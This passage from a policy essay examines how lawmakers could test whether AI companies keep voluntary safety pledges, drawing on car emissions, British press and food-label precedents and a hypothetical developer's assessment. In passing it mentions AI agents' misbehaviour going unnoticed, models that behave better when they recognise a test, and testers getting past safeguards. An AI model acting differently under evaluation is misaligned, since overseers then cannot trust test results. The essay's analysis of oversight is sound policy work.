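Incident reporting probably offers the most information for the effort it takes, because companies have to investigate serious incidents anyway. It also makes quiet periods more informative. Suppose a dangerous industry has a 20% chance of a near miss and a 1% chance of a severe event each month, while a safe industry has neither. The dangerous industry would have only a 7% chance of going a year without a near miss. If companies detected and reported every near miss, a year without one would lower a 40% estimate that the industry is dangerous to about 4%. If lawmakers could see only severe events, a quiet year would lower that estimate only to 37%. Real industries are not simply safe or dangerous, and companies can miss incidents, as OpenAI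 did when it overlooked some of its agents' misbehaviour for months. Even so, lawmakers would learn far more from a year of complete reports than from a year without a catastrophe.

Early access places a greater burden on developers, because they might have to hold back a finished model for six weeks while competitors abroad release theirs. But it is the only measure in the table designed to find a dangerous ability before the public can use it.

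In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, which they wanted the government rather than the companies to set. They are right that a report cannot stop a company from releasing a model. But they also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies keep their own commitments, and mandatory reports would help with that while Congress debates standards.

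California, New York and the EU have already passed reporting rules, though Bengio and colleagues judged in February that it was too early to tell how the first transparency laws would affect risk. More information will not necessarily lead to a decision. A series of incidents was disclosed in the summer of 2026, but the Senate talks still stalled because senators had not agreed what would be enough to make them act.

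## What procedure could decide the question?

Lawmakers who disagree about whether AI companies are keeping their promises could still agree to settle the question with a pre-set test, which fixes a measure, a deadline and a consequence before the evidence comes in. European carmakers, British newspapers, and food companies in Australia and New Zealand have all faced similar tests. All three industries fell short, with very different consequences.

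| | Carmakers | British press | Health Star labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Average CO2 per kilometre of new cars | Whether self-regulation worked | Share of intended products with the label |
| Assessor | European Commission, with national governments' data | David Calcutt, who had led the committee that set the test | Australia's food regulator and a New Zealand ministry |
| Result | 152.3 grams, against a promised 140 | Not effective | 39% and 36%, against a target of 70% |
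| Consequence | Binding limits | No law | Ministers began to make the label compulsory |

### The carmakers' 140 grams

In 1995 the average new car in the EU emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. EU governments wanted 120 grams by 2010, and the European Parliament wanted legal limits. The European Commission preferred a deal with ACEA, the European carmakers' association. In 1998 ACEA promised to cut the average for its members' new cars to 140 grams by 2008. In return, it expected the promise to be a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on the subject.

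The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) set out the terms, which were better than those of most voluntary codes. An official laboratory procedure defined the measure, and national governments would supply the data, so the Commission did not have to rely on the industry's figures. The terms also included an interim range for 2003, which was 165 to 170 grams according to DieselNet's *EU*. If ACEA missed that range or later broke the promise, the Commission would consider proposing a law.

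ACEA's average of 162.5 grams in 2003 beat the interim range, but the range was too easy. A steady fall from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have reached about 158 by 2003, so ACEA was behind schedule even though it had met the interim range. Over the next three years its average fell by less than a gram a year. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010) puts the 2008 average at 152.3 grams, so ACEA delivered roughly three-quarters of the promised cut. Japanese and Korean carmakers, who had made similar promises for 2009, came within three grams of their target, with some help from the recession.

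The Commission acted before the final result was known. The campaign group Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) says it was "already quite clear" by 2006 that ACEA would miss its target. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law by mid-2008 at the latest, according to the European Parliament (2007). The Commission said the EU would otherwise miss its own goal of 120 grams by 2012, a reason repeated in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). By finding the voluntary commitment insufficient, the Commission avoided having to prove a breach before the deadline.

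The law set an average of 130 grams, which was phased in from 2012 and took full effect only in 2015, seven years after the promise fell due. It also corrected a weakness in the original deal. ACEA had promised an average for all its members, and the old monitoring system did not show how far each manufacturer was from the new limits. Other members' reductions could therefore conceal a carmaker that did little.

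### The newspapers' 18 months

In 1989, after complaints about tabloid intrusion into private lives, the British government asked a committee led by the lawyer David Calcutt to consider new protections. David Mellor, then a Home Office minister, warned that the popular press was "drinking in the last chance saloon". Calcutt's committee reported in June 1990. It proposed that newspapers replace their ineffectual Press Council with a Press Complaints Commission and have 18 months to show that self-regulation could work. If they failed, it said, Parliament should create a statutory system for handling complaints.

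The newspapers set up the new body, the Press Complaints Commission, by January 1991. The government asked Calcutt to review the commission's progress, and in January 1993 he concluded that it was not an effective regulator. He thought it was too close to the industry, which paid for it, controlled appointments and wrote its code. He recommended a statutory tribunal, but the government formally rejected that idea in July 1995. The commission survived until 2014, when the industry replaced it after a scandal over journalists hacking people's voicemail.

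This test had a deadline, but nobody had said how many upheld complaints, ignored rulings or serious intrusions would count as failure, so newspapers could dispute the verdict, as the FTC's dissenters did over website privacy. Calcutt had also helped to set the test he judged, which looked bad even if he judged it fairly.

Ministers had a self-interested reason to reject Calcutt's advice, because they depended on newspapers for favourable coverage. They also had a good reason, because a state tribunal with power over newspapers could threaten free speech. Even if Calcutt was right that self-regulation had failed, his remedy could still have been worse. A test set in advance should therefore also specify the remedy, so that people can debate it before they know who will fail.

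### The food companies' stars

In 2014 Australia and New Zealand introduced the Health Star Rating, a voluntary label that scores packaged food on a scale of up to five stars. In 2020 food ministers set three targets for its uptake. Health Star Rating's *Uptake reports and targets* lists them as 50% of intended products by 14 November 2023, 60% a year later and 70% by 14 November 2025. If companies missed the final target, ministers would consider making the label compulsory.

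Public bodies did the counting, led by Food Standards Australia New Zealand, the food regulator, in Australia and the Ministry for Primary Industries in New Zealand (Food Regulation, *Implement and strengthen health star rating system*). After companies missed the first target, ministers asked the regulator in July 2024 to start preparing for a compulsory system, according to the label's official body, Health Star Rating (2026). The regulator did this work in case companies missed the final target too (Food Standards Australia New Zealand, *Food Ministers’ Meeting outcomes*).

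Food & Drink Business' *Ministers move to mandate health star ratings* reports that on 13 February 2026, three months after the deadline, ministers noted uptake of 39% in Australia and 36% in New Zealand and voted to begin making the label compulsory. Food Processing's *Health Star Ratings set to become regulated in Australia and NZ* (2026) reports that they asked the regulator for a formal proposal. The vote did not itself change the law, but ministers could act quickly because they already had a number and preparatory work to rely on.

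The threat failed, though, as a way of getting companies to use the label. The George Institute's *Mandatory Health Star Ratings now on the agenda* (2025) gives a separate count of 37% in 2025, down from a peak of 40% in 2019, the year before ministers set the targets. The institute's *Health leaders push for mandatory Health Star Ratings* also says companies often put stars on products that scored well and left them off those that scored badly, which defeats the purpose of a label for comparing foods.

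### Why a threat can work before any verdict

A legislative backstop is a law that a government has said it will introduce if voluntary action falls short. Ideally, companies change their conduct to avoid the law, so the government never has to introduce it.

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion and, if a company keeps misbehaving, moves up to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of its licence. Most companies cooperate near the bottom because they know harsher penalties can follow. The same idea applies to whole industries. A government can begin with self-regulation, then enforce the industry's own rules, and impose its own rules only if those steps fail.

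The middle steps matter because a government that can only choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic will usually do nothing, and companies know it. British newspapers, for example, may have judged correctly that ministers would be reluctant to set up a statutory tribunal.

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled the bargain in 1998. In simplified form, a company will accept a voluntary promise if

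cost of keeping the promise ≤ chance of a law without it × cost of complying with that law

Suppose a law would cost an AI company $100 million a year, and the company thinks there is a 30% chance of such a law if it refuses to make a promise. It should be willing to spend up to $30 million a year on voluntary safeguards. If it could match the law's protection for $60 million a year by choosing its own methods, it would promise to do so only if it thought the chance of a law was at least 60%. If the chance were lower, its promise would protect the public less than the law would. The company may also spend less than its maximum, depending on how hard the government bargains.

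The model helps explain the Health Star result. The label costs a company about the same whether it is voluntary or compulsory, so unless a law was certain, most companies would save money by waiting. The exceptions were companies with products that the stars helped to sell, which fits the selective labelling. A backstop works better if it is more demanding than the promise, or if companies get some credit for acting early.

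The car figures are consistent with the threat of a law working once it became serious. ACEA's average fell by about 1.6 grams a year from 2000 to 2006. After the Commission announced a law, it fell by 2.7 grams in 2007, 4.7 in 2008 and 7.2 in 2009, although the limits did not start to apply until 2012. Transport & Environment reports that carmakers launched fuel-saving ranges such as Volkswagen's BlueMotion partly in reaction to the coming law, but it also credits record oil prices and new car taxes. The recession also changed what people bought, so the law's share of the improvement is uncertain.

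In the AI example, the threat of a law has to continue after the company makes its promise. If the promise persuades lawmakers to turn to other subjects, and the chance of a law drops from 30% to 5%, the most the company has reason to spend drops from $30 million to $5 million. A fixed date for a verdict helps prevent this because everyone knows lawmakers will return to the subject.

### Britain's conditions for an AI law

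The UK government came close to setting a test for AI companies three months before the Seoul summit. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers accepted that every country would eventually need AI laws. But they would consider binding rules on the most capable models only if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
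- the government had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- it was not sufficiently confident that "all relevant parties" would implement voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- it was confident that compulsory measures would reduce risk significantly without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

These five conditions are sensible things to consider, but they are not a test, because the government named no measure, assessor or date, and "sufficiently confident" describes a minister's state of mind. Requiring all five also puts a heavy burden on anyone who wants a law. If the conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about a third.

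The "all relevant parties" condition is the closest to one an outsider could check. Taken literally, it is met if even one developer is careless. A government could have cited Mistral and Z.ai, whose full frameworks were still missing two years after the Seoul summit, as grounds to legislate. But because it had never defined "relevant", it could also have declined to legislate by saying the word did not cover them.

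The British government that took office in July 2024 said it intended to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by September 2026, according to Heaton (2026) in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" and urged immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers also asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government said a ban was not the right approach.

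The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but the law does not forbid the training. The argument also would not cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. Narayan was in effect saying that existing powers were enough, which is one of the 2024 conditions, but he was making a conference remark and not presenting an assessment of those powers.

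A parliamentary hearing came closer to a procedure that could decide the question. On 13 October, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety. Immediately afterwards, it put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then it questioned the AI Security Institute and officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

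Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds;
2. no legal power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent check on companies' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and internal use;
5. no proof of safety before release;
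6. no duty to report incidents;
7. no power to restrict or stop deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. poor arrangements for liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee noted that the AI Security Institute's work depends on companies' cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company. This affects how confident the government can be in voluntary measures, while the missing powers are relevant to whether existing law is enough. But a company may provide access without being legally required to, so a gap in the law is not evidence of a broken promise. The list mostly shows what the government could not do if companies stopped cooperating.

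On 30 November Burnham gave MPs four principles: human control at every level, transparency with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. He called them the start of a conversation and attached no dates or penalties to them. In the transcript, which the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham also quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

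Nobody appears to have applied the 2024 conditions. The committee did not work through them in its summary, Burnham did not mention them when he set out his principles, and there is no sign of a government finding on whether they have been met. Because nobody has a duty to apply them, they are easy to forget, particularly after a change of government.

### A procedure for the Seoul commitments

A better procedure would give someone that duty. For example, the UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, could set a test for every developer whose best model is less than a year behind the leading one. The dates and figures here are illustrative, but officials could make each step specific enough to carry out.

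| Failure | What the assessor measures | Consequence of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether every developer in the group has signed and published a framework | The same legal duties for all of them |
| Compliance | Whether each company ran the tests and applied the safeguards its framework required before each release | A deadline to correct the fault, then compulsory audits and fines |
| Dilution | Whether any change since the baseline protects the public less | A legal minimum that companies cannot rewrite |
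| Ineffectiveness | Whether the framework changed any decision about building, securing or releasing a model | More demanding requirements |
| Insufficiency | How often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, compared with a limit the government has set | Binding limits, and a power to block releases |

The procedure would have six steps:

1. By January 2027 the government publishes the measures, the pass marks and a draft bill for each consequence.
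2. On 1 March 2027 the assessor records the baseline. It archives each company's framework, lists its safeguards, tests its current models and takes a confidential copy of its release plans.
3. On 1 September 2027 the assessor publishes an interim report. A company that has provided too little evidence has 30 days to supply the rest.
4. On 1 March 2028 the assessor closes the evidence and sends each company its draft findings.
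5. Each company has 30 days to reply. The assessor corrects any mistakes and publishes the reply with its final report.
6. Companies have 60 days to put right what they can. The government then introduces the bills that match the remaining failures, or explains to Parliament why it will not.

Keeping a copy of a company's release plans is an easy way to gather evidence on whether its safety commitments changed its behavior. If the company planned to release a model in June but launched it in August, the assessor could see the delay without relying on the company's later account. The assessor would still have to rule out causes other than the company's safety framework, such as a shortage of chips.

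The assessor should be neither the body that wrote the test nor one that needs the companies' goodwill. The AI Security Institute has the expertise but would be an awkward choice, because companies could respond to an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its access. The institute could instead run the technical tests for a separate panel that Parliament would appoint and fund.

At first the panel would have no legal right to see test results and logs, so it would rely on companies to share them voluntarily. The panel would count a refusal as a miss on the measure in question, and repeated refusals would lead to the mildest of the draft bills, a duty to disclose. If a company cooperated and the evidence was still unclear, the panel would run more tests. Companies would then have no reason to withhold evidence, and an honest company would not fail just because the science was uncertain.

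A disclosure duty needs less proof than a power to block releases. The panel might therefore accept a probable failure to disclose as grounds for the duty, but want much stronger evidence that the remaining risk was too high before supporting a power to block releases.

Legislators in the United States have already drafted several of these steps. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. A revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Delays like that are a good reason to write the law while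 the test is still running.

Britain has limited reach because most leading developers are in the United States or China. It could set conditions for selling a model in Britain but could not stop a company from training one in California. The same procedure would have more force if the United States or the EU ran it, or if several governments agreed to use one panel's findings.

### One company's result

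Marlow is a hypothetical developer that signed the Seoul commitments. Its framework requires its strongest safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In the baseline test in March 2027, outside testers get past its safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%. The government has set a limit of 10%.

Marlow plans to release a new model on 1 June. Its framework calls for extra tests, so it waits until 29 June, and internal emails show that the sales team objected. This is decent evidence that the promise had an effect. But Marlow launches before finishing a required test of hacking ability. It completes the test nine days later, and the result is reassuring.

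In January 2028 Marlow prepares a more capable model. Three weeks before the launch, it changes "novice" to "trained biologist" in its framework. Marlow's own test results would have required the strongest safeguards under the old wording but do not under the new one. Testers then get past the safeguards in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. If the true rate were 10%, they would succeed at least 30 times in only about 2% of such tests, so the panel concludes in its draft report that Marlow has exceeded the limit.

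Marlow replies that eight of the 30 successes produced nothing beyond what is in an undergraduate textbook. The panel checks and agrees, which leaves 22 successes, or 11%. A model exactly at the limit would succeed at least that often about one time in three, so the panel withdraws the finding and orders 1,000 more attempts. Marlow also defends the new threshold, citing research in which novices failed at laboratory work even with a model's help. But the research appeared after Marlow changed the threshold, and an outside reviewer finds that the company had no comparable evidence at the time.

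| Failure | Final finding on Marlow | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Minor breach | Marlow must finish required tests before its next launch |
| Dilution | Missed | Marlow has 60 days to restore the old threshold |
| Ineffectiveness | Passed | Nothing |
| Insufficiency | Unclear | More tests |

If Marlow restores the threshold and applies the safeguards that the threshold requires, the government does not need to introduce the minimum standards bill in response to Marlow's conduct. If Marlow refuses, the government introduces the bill, even if every other developer has behaved well.

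Coverage needs a separate finding because it concerns the whole industry. If another leading developer has never signed, Marlow cannot fix that, and the government should extend the same duties to every developer that sells in Britain. The procedure can therefore end with a narrow law on coverage, a correction by one company and an open question about risk. That would be more useful to lawmakers than a single verdict on whether self-regulation has worked.

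### Will companies game the measures?

Some AI companies will try to game the procedure, as food companies did when they put health stars mainly on their healthier products. Carmakers similarly gamed the official laboratory emissions test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimates that the gap between emissions in the laboratory and on the road grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% by the mid-2010s. Much of that growth came after the EU made its emissions target compulsory, so gaming is a problem for laws as well as for voluntary promises.

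The panel can make its tests harder to game. It should publish what it measures and the pass mark, but not the exact requests its testers will send. It should choose which releases to examine and use ordinary accounts for some tests. It should also report each company's result separately, since an industry average would conceal a careless developer, as happened with cars. Because a company must be able to see the evidence when it replies, testers will need new requests each year.

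None of this would fully solve the problem of models that recognise a test and behave better during it. The panel could compare test results with incidents and the company's logs of ordinary use. If a model behaved well in tests but badly elsewhere, the panel should give more weight to its behaviour elsewhere.

### Will companies sign only vague promises?

If companies can be penalized only for breaking clear promises, lawyers will advise them to be vague. The procedure would make this worse if it tested each company only against its own written commitments. The panel should therefore treat an undefined threshold as a missing one, and apply the government's limit on remaining risk whatever a company's framework says. The dilution measure would also stop a company from replacing a clear commitment with a vague one after the baseline.

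A company could still refuse to take part or withdraw from the Seoul commitments. Either would be a coverage failure and lead to legal duties, hastening the law the company wanted to avoid. But this deters companies only if they believe the law will come. ACEA accepted a numerical target in 1998, when the European Parliament was already asking for legal limits. AI companies that expect no law have less reason to accept such a target.

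### Will politicians ignore the result?

They did in Britain in 1995, and no procedure can force a legislature to pass a law. But a legislature could pass the backstop now, with a clause that brings each part into force on a set date if the panel reports the matching failure. Politicians would then have to vote to stop the law, whereas today they can stop it by doing nothing.

The clause would have to work automatically. After the phone-hacking scandal, the UK Parliament passed a provision in 2013 to put financial pressure on newspapers that stayed outside an officially recognised regulator. Parliament let ministers decide when the provision would start, but they never set a date, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

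An automatic law could also take effect for a bad reason, for example if a test became obsolete halfway through the year. Lawmakers could therefore allow themselves one delay of up to six months, provided they record the vote and publish their reasons.

A conditional law might be easier to pass than an ordinary one. Lawmakers who trust the companies would expect it never to apply, and those who distrust them would expect it to apply soon, so both groups could vote for it. Anyone who thinks AI laws do harm even when companies break their promises would still oppose it. In Congress, senators who could not agree on what a regulator should do would have to settle much of that disagreement before they could write the conditional law.
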